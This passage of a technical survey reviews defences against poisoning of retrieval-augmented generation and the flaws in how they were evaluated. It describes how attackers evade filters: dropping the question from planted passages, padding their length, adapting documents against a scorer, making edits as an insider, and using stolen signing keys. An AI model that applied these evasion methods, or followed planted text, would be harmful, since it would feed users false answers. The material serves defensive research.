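Kumar and Sahaym checked how 21 published evaluations of defences built their poisoned documents. Eight verifiably used passages that contained the question, including the evaluations of TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG and RAGForensics. Five others had a different giveaway. In four, the planted text repeated the same fragment two to ten times. In the fifth, the planted passages were mostly 119 to 162 words long and the clean ones exactly 100, so a word count separated them almost perfectly. Two had neither giveaway, and six didn't publish enough detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate for the setting in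 use.

Kumar and Sahaym ran a set of filters on PoisonedRAG's original Natural Questions passages, then deleted the question from each passage and ran the filters again to measure the question's effect. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages for their target questions.

| Filter | Misses, question included | Misses, question deleted | Sound documents rejected (before, after) |
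|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage only | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| The researchers' own trained scorer | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Search for the question's wording | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

The last row is a plain text search, included as a reference point. With the question in place, it missed nothing and rejected few sound documents, and no filter beat it on both rates. RAGuard's results worsened most when the question was deleted. RAGuard compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and measures the passage's similarity to the question. A question at the front of the passage could affect both measures.

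In a second collection, made from medical abstracts, the planted passages were much shorter than the sound documents, so a filter that only counted words made no errors. When Kumar and Sahaym lengthened the planted passages to match the sound documents, the miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering stage rose from zero to 83%, presumably because the filler made the planted passages less alike. They used shuffled words as filler because real prose would also have changed the content. With real prose, the miss rate was 78%.

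The paper is still under review, and its experiments are small, with 40 test questions in each of four collections. The researchers wrote most of the filters' code themselves from published descriptions, and outside Natural Questions they generated the planted passages from templates. The presence of the question and the difference in length predicted fairly well which collections would be easy for filters in general, but they predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. The Natural Questions result is the most reliable because it uses another group's text and changes only one thing.

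### What this means for language-model screens

None of the ten filters in that study uses a language model to judge whether a document is true. Most are statistical, using word probabilities, vector distances or clusters, and one uses a small classifier to detect contradictions between documents. The results therefore don't show that a language model's verdicts would become much less accurate if the question were missing. They still matter for language-model screens, which have been tested on the same passages. According to Kumar and Sahaym, the TrustRAG paper describes deleting the question as its default, but the released code has no option to do so.

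Including the question in planted passages can inflate TrustRAG's results by changing which documents are retrieved. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released clustering code on the top five documents for 100 questions. When the planted passages included the question, they filled an average of 4.79 of the five places, and clustering removed every document for 84 of the questions. The knowledge stage would then have had nothing to judge, and the answering model would have answered from memory. TrustRAG's low attack success rates with five planted documents may therefore be a poor measure of how well the model judges documents. Without the question, planted passages filled an average of 2.40 places, and clustering removed 85% of them.

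A language model might also notice the repeated question. Two tests by Jung and colleagues, with HotpotQA questions and Llama-3.1-8B, suggest that this matters little for a screen that judges each document separately. In the first, they replaced the exact question in three older attacks with a paraphrase. The attacks' success rate against the per-document filter rose by only about two to three points (from 60.0% to 62.6% for PoisonedRAG, for example), and TrustRAG's results changed by less than three points. A paraphrase keeps the content of the question, though, so this test can't show what happens when the question is absent.

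In the second test, they ran their own attack with and without the question.

| Defence | ASR, question included | ASR, question absent |
|---|---|---|
| Per-document language-model filter | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| TrustRAG | 10.4% | 29.1% |
| Text match against the question | 7.8% | 75.2% |

The per-document filter did badly whether or not the documents contained the question. TrustRAG let through nearly three times as many attacks when the question was absent, probably because the shared question had made otherwise varied documents appear similar in the clustering stage.

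The text match drops any document with wording close to the user's question. It held PoisonedRAG to 7.6%, about the same as TrustRAG's 8.2%. It held a single CorruptRAG document to 5.5%, compared with 30.0% for TrustRAG. When a string comparison does as well as several calls to a language model, the test can't show how much the model's knowledge or judgement contributed.

### Why a good ranking can hide a failed threshold

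Many filters give each document a suspicion score and block everything above a fixed threshold. Researchers often summarise such a filter's performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 1 means that every poisoned document scores higher than every sound one, and random scores would give 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay high even when the threshold no longer separates poisoned documents from sound ones.

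Suppose a filter blocks any page that scores above 0.50. It scores the four sound pages about Velmere's tramway between 0.05 and 0.20, and the hobbyist's false page at 0.90. The attacker then rewrites the false page to remove the cue that raised its score, and the score falls to 0.30. The AUROC is still 1 because the false page still scores higher than all the others, but the filter now lets it through, whereas a threshold of 0.25 would have blocked it.

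Kumar and Sahaym found something similar when they tested their own scorer on the lengthened medical passages. Its AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but its miss rate rose from zero to 98.6%. The scorer had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so the added words lowered the planted passages' scores until nearly all were below its threshold. At a threshold that rejected 5% of sound documents, it would have missed 32.1% of the planted passages.

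An operator can reduce this problem without seeing the new attack, because setting a false-positive rate requires only the scores of sound documents. In a test with real prose as the filler, lowering the threshold this way reduced the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and increased the share of sound documents rejected by about 1.5 percentage points.

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 when the question was removed, and even at a 5% false-positive rate it missed 79.6% of the passages. A new threshold can't fix a ranking that has broken down. The paper's claim that the ranking holds up while the decision fails therefore rests mainly on the researchers' own scorer. That scorer's failure wasn't inevitable, since a different type of model trained on the same inputs missed none of the lengthened passages.

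A language model that replies only ACCEPT or REJECT has no scores to rank and no threshold to adjust. It has one miss rate and one false-positive rate, and changing the prompt or model can shift both. An accuracy figure alone can hide such a shift, as it would have for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on recent social media posts.

Reported figures can also mislead readers when a paper's best detection rate and best false-alarm rate come from different settings. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called TRACE, which raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across the retrieved documents. TRACE detected over 90% of attacks with nearly every model at one setting and raised false alarms on about 8% of clean questions at a stricter one, but no single setting achieved both. A middle setting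 detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

Chen and colleagues compared TRACE with RAGForensics at the setting that favoured detection. TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks and RAGForensics 85% to 99%, but the comparison includes no false-alarm rate for either. The false-alarm rate also depends on which clean questions a tester chooses. At the middle setting, TRACE's rate rose from 13% to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three retrieved documents supported the right answer. Good retrieval produces this kind of agreement between documents, so a detector could do worst on the questions where the collection is most helpful.

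### When poisoned documents are rare

Let π be the share of fetched documents that are poisoned, s the share of those that the screen detects, and f its false-positive rate. The share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

Suppose that one retrieved document in 10,000 is poisoned, and the screen detects 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Among 10,000 documents, it flags on average 0.9 poisoned documents and about 500 sound ones, so only 0.18% of flagged documents are poisoned. In a test where half the documents are poisoned, about 95% of the documents the same screen flags would be poisoned.

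Over 100,000 questions with five documents each, this screen would catch 45 of 50 poisoned documents and discard about 25,000 sound ones. If its errors are independent, the chance that a question with five sound documents loses at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

With ten documents per question, 40% of questions would lose at least one document if errors were independent. Errors on the same question are probably correlated, since a screen that wrongly flags one encyclopedia entry may also flag others that agree with it. Fewer questions would then lose a document, but those affected would tend to lose several.

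Losing one passage does little harm if the others also contain the answer. But for most questions that Zhang and colleagues tested on the original Natural Questions collection, the retriever returned only one passage with the correct answer. For such a question, a 5% false-positive rate means a 5% chance of losing the only useful passage.

Whether the screen is worth using depends on the relative cost of its errors. Let ρ be the cost of passing a poisoned document divided by the cost of blocking a sound one. Under a standard rule that Kumar and Sahaym use, the operator should block a document when the probability that it is poisoned is at least

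1 / (1 + ρ).

If missing a poisoned document does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one (ρ = 20, the highest example value), blocking a document makes sense only if the probability that it is poisoned is at least about 4.8%. For a flagged document in the example, that probability is only 0.18%, so blocking it makes sense only if a miss does at least 555 times as much harm as a false rejection. That could be true of a medical dosing tool, but probably not of a search assistant for hobbyists. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or roughly one sound document in 11,000.

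What matters here is the share of poison among the fetched documents, which can be very different from its share of the whole collection. Jung and colleagues poisoned only 0.019% of the HotpotQA collection in their tests, but they chose questions that matched the planted documents, so poison made up a large part of what the retriever returned. A deployed system would retrieve the same concentration of poison for a targeted question and almost none for other questions. An average over all questions would therefore overstate the danger for most users and understate it for those who ask a targeted question.

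### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. Seven of the attacks tried to make the system give a chosen false answer, and the other six tried to make it refuse to answer. The table gives the success rates of four of the attacks on Natural Questions, along with the share of questions answered correctly under PoisonedRAG.

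| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Planted instructions | Jamming | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 94% | 87% | 27% |
| Rephrasing the question | 62% | 83% | 93% | 97% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 94% | 88% | 27% |
| Vector-norm filter | 61% | 89% | 94% | 87% | 27% |
| Astute RAG | 58% | 69% | 42% | 1% | 39% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 41% | 0% | 39% |
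| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 28% | 11% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 68% |

The perplexity and vector-norm filters had almost no effect. Astute RAG nearly eliminated jamming but lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate by only four points. InstructRAG, which has the model write out its reasoning about the documents, had similar results. Jamming documents don't contain a rival answer, so they may be less likely to mislead a model that can answer correctly without them than a page that presents a false date as fact.

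Zhang and colleagues conclude that current defences don't provide robust protection and that TrustRAG only partly reduces the attacks. The Natural Questions results support this for most defences, but TrustRAG held the success rates of all seven false-answer attacks to between 3% and 6%.

Those low rates may be due more to clustering than to the model's judgement. The benchmark's retrieval scores imply that planted passages made up over 90% of the retrieved texts in both the PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG tests, so the clustering stage had several similar ones to find. TrustRAG's accuracy also stayed between 68% and 72% under all seven attacks, possibly because the model was mostly answering from what it learned in training. The planted passages contained the target question here too.

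The retriever returned practically none of the documents planted by Phantom, one of the failed attacks, so the results give an idea of how much the defences reduce accuracy when they have almost nothing to remove. Without a defence, the system answered 99% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 98% with InstructRAG, 95% with Astute RAG, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG, which gave the best protection against false answers, therefore lowered accuracy by 17 points.

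### Language models as scorers

An attack success rate also depends on how researchers score the replies. Exact matching, the phrase search used in the PoisonedRAG experiments, can miss an answer that is worded differently, and it can count a reply as a successful attack when the reply mentions the false answer only to reject it. If a system replied that Velmere's tramway opened in 1904, not 1921, exact matching would count the reply as both a correct answer and a successful attack.

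Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, scored the same experiments by exact matching and with a language model, Phi-3-medium, as judge. Their defence prevents the answering model from relating words in different retrieved documents while processing them. The table gives the attack success rates on 1,000 Natural Questions items, each with five retrieved documents, one of them planted.

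| Answering model | Ordinary reading, exact match | Ordinary reading, judge | With the defence, exact match | With the defence, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 45% | 53% | 27% | 28% |
| Qwen-7B | 54% | 61% | 39% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 63% | 39% | 33% |

The defence helps by both measures, but the size of the benefit differs. For Mistral-7B, the reduction was 16 points by exact matching and 30 points according to the judge. Whether the judge gave higher or lower rates than exact matching also depended on the question set, and on TriviaQA it gave lower ones. Dekel and colleagues found that the relative performance of the defences they tested was the same under both methods, so either seems adequate for ranking them. But a difference of a few points between two papers means very little if they scored replies differently.

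Jung and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against three human annotators, who labelled the replies to 100 HotpotQA questions under each of seven defences. The judge's labels matched the annotators' majority label 93.29% of the time on average, and between 89% and 98% of the time for individual defences. The average attack success rate was 60.4% by the judge's labels and 59.4% by the annotators'.

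The averages are this close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Based on the published rates, the judge wrongly counted 27 failed attacks as successes and 20 successful attacks as failures among the 700 replies. With TrustRAG, the judge counted 29 successes and the annotators counted 26, but they agreed on only 23. The other 6 successes the judge counted, about a fifth of its total, were therefore mistakes.

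Wrongly counted successes matter more for strong defences, because a few of them can make up a large share of a low rate. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rate wouldn't correct this. The same judge gave rates as low as 1.6% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the answering model, so it doesn't wrongly count a constant share of replies. The human check covered only one attack, one question set and one answering model.

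Judges sometimes reject a false reference answer, which could be a problem here because the attacker's target is always false. This had little effect in this check, since the judge missed only 20 of the 416 successes the annotators identified.

High agreement in scoring doesn't show that the same model could screen documents. The scorer receives the question, the reply and the attacker's answer, and only has to check whether the reply gives that answer. It can score a reply that says 1921 without any information about when the tramway opened. A screening model receives a document with no indication of what an attacker wants or whether there is an attacker, so it has to identify which claim matters and determine whether it is true.

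RAGForensics falls between these tasks because its prompt includes the wrong answer that a user reported. With that answer, even the small model Phi-4-mini detected 85% to 93% of attacks in tests by Chen and colleagues. The per-document filter was not given a reported answer. Scoring also becomes less reliable without a known target. In the dialogue study, which had no such target, a small judge model's ratings of dangerous advice barely agreed with people's ratings.

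### What a sound test has to report

Kumar and Sahaym propose six reporting rules, most of which apply directly to language-model screens. Researchers should report how often the planted documents contain the target question and how their lengths compare with those of sound documents. They should remove at least two such cues separately and report the result even when removing one changes nothing. If an edited document gets past the screen, they should confirm that the retriever still returns it and that it still makes the false claim.

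Papers should report the miss rate and false-positive rate at the same setting, the one an operator would use. Comparisons between defences should hold the false-positive rate equal. Kumar and Sahaym don't count a zero miss rate as detection if the filter rejects more than half of the sound documents. Papers should also state how many different scores a filter produces, because moving the threshold has little effect when most documents receive nearly the same score. For a screen that only accepts or rejects, researchers could show how the two error rates trade off by testing several prompts or using the probability the model gives to each verdict.

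A test needs many sound documents to establish that a screen's false-positive rate is low. If a screen wrongly rejects none of n independent sound documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sound documents without an error, and more if many of them came from the same questions. Each combination of collection and attack in Kumar and Sahaym's study had only 400 candidate documents, including the poisoned ones, so even if the measured rate were zero, the true rate could still be 0.75% or more.

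If a screen relies on memory, the paper should also report closed-book accuracy and clean accuracy with the screen running, on questions the model can answer and on questions it can't. It should report results with a single planted document separately, and include how often the screen removes every document.

The test should include an attacker who knows the defence. Kumar and Sahaym's scorer seemed to work well on Natural Questions, but when they tested it against an attacker who could query it and adjust each document in response, 97.7% of the adjusted documents got through. If a language model scores the replies, people should check a sample from each defence, and check more replies from the defences that seem to work best.

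## Checks that do not depend on what the model remembers

Some ways of screening a retrieved document do not require the answer to the question. The system can compare the document with the others retrieved, check it against an outside record, or check where it came from. An attacker can get around these checks too, by planting more documents, exploiting gaps in the record, or getting into a trusted source.

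### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG stops a planted passage from affecting how the model reads the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the retrieved passages into small groups and had the model answer the question from each group separately. With one passage per group, a planted passage can corrupt only one answer. Larger groups give the model more context for each answer, but they produce fewer answers, so each planted passage can corrupt a larger share of them.

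The system can't simply count identical answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing but don't match. Xiang and colleagues developed two ways to combine them:

- **Keywords.** The system extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the ones that appear in enough answers, and the model writes the final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages.
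- **Token probabilities.** The model predicts the next token from each group separately, and the system adds up the probabilities. If the two highest totals are too close, the system can use the token that the model would have written without any documents.

The keyword method keeps retrieved text away from the final answer, much as Cordon-MAS does. The other method can fall back on the model's memory when the passages are inconclusive.

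In the Velmere example, the four sound pages produce the answer 1904 and the hobbyist's page produces 1921. If a keyword has to appear in at least three answers, the system keeps 1904 and drops 1921.

### What RobustRAG's certificate guarantees

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no set of up to k′ planted passages would make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions. It starts with the k − k′ sound passages that would remain after the planted ones took their places. If v₁ of these passages support the leading answer and v₂ support the runner-up, the leading answer is safe when

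v₁ − v₂ > k′,

because each planted passage can add only one vote to the runner-up.

For free text, the procedure works out which keywords would always survive, which could never survive, and which the attacker could influence. It generates an answer for every combination of the keywords in that last group and takes the worst result. If the group has more than 15 keywords, the procedure certifies nothing, because there are too many combinations to check.

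On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. In the main tests, which allowed for one planted passage among ten, it was certified to answer 38% of questions correctly whatever that passage contained. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%, but those results hold only for the attacks tested.

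Computing a certificate requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be sound. Certificates therefore measure performance on a test set and can't be used to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

### Finding the largest consistent set

Reducing answers to keywords loses detail, especially in longer answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also had the model answer from each document separately, but they used the answers to choose which documents to keep. Their procedure has four steps:

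1. The model answers the question from each document, and the system drops documents that lead to "I don't know".
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. The system links two documents if the probability of a contradiction is at least 50%.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents with no links between them. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
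4. The model reads the documents in that set and writes the final answer.

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten retrieved documents, one of which contained a planted instruction. The Natural Questions figures are percentages of correct answers. For the biographies, GPT-4o graded the text from 0 to 100.

| | Natural Questions, no attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked last | Biographies, no attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked last |
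|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Both defences largely withstood the attack. Without an attack, RobustRAG's biographies scored about 20 points lower than those from ordinary RAG, while ReliabilityRAG's scored about one point lower. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted facts.

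ReliabilityRAG favors higher-ranked documents on the assumption that attackers will struggle to reach the top of the results. This is plausible for web search engines, which have long had to resist ranking manipulation. Xiang and colleagues don't treat rank as reliable, because attackers can manipulate it. Their assumption seems safer for a collection ranked only by similarity to the question, where PoisonedRAG passages took nearly all the top places.

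If the NLI model made no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents were planted, ReliabilityRAG would keep exactly the sound ones. Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for an imperfect NLI model, which applies when at most a fifth of the documents are planted. The chance of keeping a planted document then falls towards zero as the number of documents grows, but one of the conditions is

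ε₁ < μ / m, with μ < ½,

where ε₁ is the chance that the NLI model wrongly finds a contradiction between two sound answers, and m is the number of sound documents. With eight sound documents, ε₁ has to be below 6.25%, and with sixteen it has to be below about 3.1%. The NLI model they used is 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures combine several kinds of error, so they don't give ε₁, but they also don't establish that the condition holds.

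### When most of the documents are false

Suppose all the sound pages give 1904, and an attacker plants more pages giving 1921. Each new planted page pushes a sound page out of the five retrieved documents.

| Planted pages | Sound pages | Keyword found in at least three answers | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1904 | The four sound pages |
| 2 | 3 | 1904 | The three sound pages |
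| 3 | 2 | 1921 | The three planted pages |

With three planted pages, both methods discard the correct year. A better contradiction detector wouldn't help, because the links show only that three pages disagree with the other two, and they would be the same if 1921 were correct.

The attacker may succeed without planting a majority of the five pages. If the council history and the newspaper report don't give the model a clear answer, only two of the sound pages are useful. Two planted pages would then produce a tie, and ReliabilityRAG would choose whichever pair included the highest-ranked page. On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues usually found only one correct passage per question, so two planted passages could outnumber it.

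Retrieving more documents helps if enough of them address the question. A version of ReliabilityRAG that samples small groups of documents still performed reasonably well when 40% of the 50 retrieved documents were planted. But Shen and colleagues had removed irrelevant documents from this test and put the planted ones at the lowest ranks, which favoured their method.

### Looking for signs of tampering

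If agreement can't identify the true side, a screen might look for other evidence that a document is false. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combined several kinds of evidence in a system called the Evaluation Agent. It gives each set of retrieved documents and the resulting answer a trust score,

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P),

where F is how strongly the documents support the answer according to an NLI model, C is how well the documents agree with each other, and P is an estimate of the probability of poisoning. The signals behind P include phrases that override instructions, odd formatting, and contradictions between the two halves of a document. The agent raises an alarm if T is below 0.5. If P is above 0.70, the agent also reduces T by up to 40%, since P alone could otherwise lower it by only 0.25.

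The researchers tested the agent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. About 15 of the 100 samples in each run came from altered documents.

| Alteration | Share of altered samples caught |
|---|---|
| Instruction added | 100% |
| Contradicting statement added | 53% |
| Misleading qualifiers added | 20% |
| Names or numbers swapped | 0% |

In a test that mixed the four types, the agent was 91% accurate and raised no false alarms, but it caught only six of the 15 altered samples (40%). A system that trusted everything would have been 85% accurate. The agent may have missed some altered samples because the retriever didn't return the altered document.

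The formula shows why swapped facts got through. F measures whether the documents support the answer, so if the model copies 1921 from the hobbyist's page, that page raises F. P averaged about 0.32 for swapped facts, which contributes 0.17 to the score. If F were 0.9, T would be 0.60 with C at only 0.2, so the agent would trust the answer even though the documents disagreed.

On FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, the agent was 73% accurate, again compared with 85% for trusting everything. Its results also depended on the answering model's style. Qwen 3.5 35B gave longer, more cautious answers than Llama 3.3 70B, which lowered F and caused 21 to 23 false alarms among 85 clean samples. The check added about 14.7 seconds per sample when the NLI model ran on an ordinary processor. Giri and colleagues conclude that catching swapped facts requires outside knowledge, such as a structured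 database.

### Looking a document up in a record

An official record can supply outside knowledge about a narrow question, such as whether a newer document has replaced an older one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) compared LLM judges that had access to such a record with a program that looked documents up in it. The comparison used 48 replacements among the Internet's technical standards, as recorded by their publisher.

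For each replacement, a judge reviewed an answer that cited the old document after the new one had replaced it. The judge could see both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but the researchers had removed any sentences in the abstracts that said one document replaced the other. To check for false alarms, they also tested the judges on 48 correct answers citing older documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced.

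When given the correct status from the record, three of the judges caught all 48 outdated citations and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. The lookup alone caught all 48, so the judges added nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrongly flagged four of the updated documents, which the lookup wouldn't have done.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The lookup caught none of those 24. The table shows how many the judges caught with the same record presented in different ways.

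| What the judge received besides the texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| "In force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| "No replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Status labelled as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

A judge can therefore help when the record has gaps, but every judge caught more cases from the texts alone than with the record presented as authoritative. The wording "no replacement recorded" led to far fewer catches, even though it was true. In most of the missed cases, the judges raised no objection. When the researchers later let them report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 cases, and the other judges for at most three.

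Warning the judges about gaps restored most of the lost detections for three of them, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of the 48 updated documents, the same number as when it saw only the texts. It had flagged none of them when it saw the record without a warning. Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing the two case by case.

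An operator could instead run the lookup first, then send documents with no recorded replacement to a judge that sees only the texts. Nobody has tested this arrangement directly, but the published counts imply that it would have caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. When the judges saw the incomplete record without a warning, Gemini caught 25, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught 33 each, and Gemma caught 23. The judges would still wrongly flag between six and nine of the 48 updated documents, as they did when they saw only the texts.

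These results come from one collection, where a new document often has nearly the same title and abstract as the one it replaces. When the titles differed, Gemma caught only two of 15 replacements by reading the texts. The record is also narrower than a screen for poisoned documents. It can show that a page is current, but a current page can still give the wrong year for Velmere's tramway.

### Whether models weigh sources sensibly

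People often trust an encyclopedia over an anonymous post even when they know little about the subject. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined whether models do the same. The researchers invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that the models couldn't answer from memory. GPT-4o wrote documents about them in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and fan fiction, and the researchers labelled each document with a matching web address. Every prompt to the tested models included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

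The table gives the range of error rates across different sources.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only an unreliable source has the answer | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Choose the reliable source when two disagree | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Write a summary without using the unreliable source | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

The models were much better at choosing between two sources than at rejecting a single bad one. When o3 chose between two sources, its error rate was 8% or less for all but one pair, but it almost always repeated an unreliable source when it had no other. A planted page about an obscure subject could easily be the only page that answers the question.

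The models could correctly identify the more reliable sources when asked directly. But while planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a fan fiction page as needing corroboration, then included a grant programme that appeared only on that page. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models mostly did better at choosing between sources, so newer ones may have improved. An operator can avoid relying on the model to leave out unreliable claims by applying rules about sources before the model reads any documents.

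### Verifying where a document came from

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposed such rules for government collections. Each document carries a digital signature, which shows who signed it and whether anyone has changed the text since. The system rejects documents with missing or forged signatures. It also assigns each source a trust value τ, from 1.0 for official legal texts to 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material left over from before the system was introduced, and ranks documents by

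similarity × τ^α,

where α controls how much trust matters. With α = 1, a hobbyist's page with a similarity of 0.90 and a trust value of 0.1 would score 0.09. A council history with a similarity of 0.70 and a trust value of 0.8 would score 0.56. The digitised newspaper report would probably fall in the ranking too if nobody had signed it.

A second layer compares new documents with the existing collection and flags any that seem to contradict official sources or lack support. The table gives attack success rates for 200 Natural Questions items.

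| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and content checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

Provenance checks fail when a trusted source is compromised, because a signature shows who approved a document but not whether it is true. If an attacker stole the transport museum's signing key, a page giving 1921 would have a valid signature and a high trust value. Signatures alone gave no protection against insiders in this test.

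The content checks stopped insiders from adding false documents, but they may also block real updates. In one of Patil's examples, an insider changes a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. A check that compares the new figure with existing documents would treat a genuine increase the same way. The test used 500 existing passages and 63 attack documents, with no mention of legitimate additions. The 0% false-positive rate therefore doesn't show how the checks would handle new facts.

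Insiders could also edit existing documents, which the content checks don't examine. Changing one number in each of 20 documents gave an attack success rate of 17.5%. Storing a digital fingerprint of every approved document would reveal such changes, but an insider who can approve updates could also approve the false version.

Patil also claims that if a share p of the collection has valid signatures, the success rate for outsiders can't exceed (1 − p) times the rate without a defence. That doesn't follow if the system accepts new unsigned documents. PoisonedRAG needed only five passages among millions to affect a chosen question, so even a small unsigned section could be enough for an attack. The protection comes from refusing unsigned additions, which a high percentage of signed documents can't replace.

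### Passing trust between related documents

Many collections have no signatures, but users may report whether individual documents are reliable. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a small number of such reports to estimate the reliability of other documents. Their system links documents that share a source or support each other, and separately links those that contradict each other. It then gives each document i a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise

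Σ_support wᵢⱼ(τᵢ − τⱼ)² + Σ_conflict wᵢⱼ(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² + λ Σ_feedback (τᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where wᵢⱼ is the confidence in a link, yᵢ is close to 1 for documents that users marked as reliable and close to 0 for those they marked as unreliable, and λ sets the weight of the feedback. The first sum gives supporting documents similar scores, and the second prevents contradictory documents from both scoring high.

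If the museum's page and the hobbyist's page contradict each other, giving either one a score of 1 and the other a 0 satisfies the second sum perfectly. User feedback breaks this tie. If users mark the museum's page as reliable, the score of the hobbyist's page falls, along with the scores of pages that support it. If the hobbyist's false page misleads users into marking it as reliable, the museum's score falls instead.

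With feedback on 30% of documents, the share of sound documents among the five retrieved rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the question set and retriever. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, the system answered 49% of questions correctly, while ordinary RAG answered 31%. When the system used the feedback without passing it to related documents, it answered 36% correctly.

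Part of that gain was artificial, because each simulated source group contained only sound documents or only false ones. Links based on a shared source therefore never joined a sound document to a false one. Without those links, accuracy was 44%, which is probably a better guide to how well the method would work elsewhere.

Li and Chen also simulated the feedback, which still helped when 40% of the labels were wrong. Those errors were random, but an attacker could submit many false reports about the same page. Links based on a shared source create another risk, because a page planted on the museum's website would inherit the museum's good reputation.

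The system calculates trust scores in advance, so they add little time to each query. Building the links took about 10 to 18 minutes for collections of 805 to 1,037 documents. The method compares every pair of documents, so at the same speed a collection of 100,000 would take nearly four months. A larger system would have to limit the comparison to documents on similar subjects.

### How these checks compare with memory

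The table compares the approaches on a question for which the system retrieves five documents.

| What the screen uses | What has to be available | Easiest way around it | Cost per query | Treatment of new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, as in TrustRAG | A correct answer in the model's memory | Target a question the model can't answer | Three model calls | May reject them or be unable to judge them |
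| Agreement between documents | More useful sound documents than planted ones | Plant more documents | Six model calls, five of which can run at once | Rejects a correction that most documents contradict |
| An outside record | A complete and current record | Target something the record doesn't cover | Almost nothing for a lookup, or one model call for a judge | Accepts them once someone updates the record |
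| Source and signature | Trustworthy sources and secure signing | Compromise a trusted source | About 10 milliseconds in RAGShield | Accepts signed updates unless a content check blocks them |

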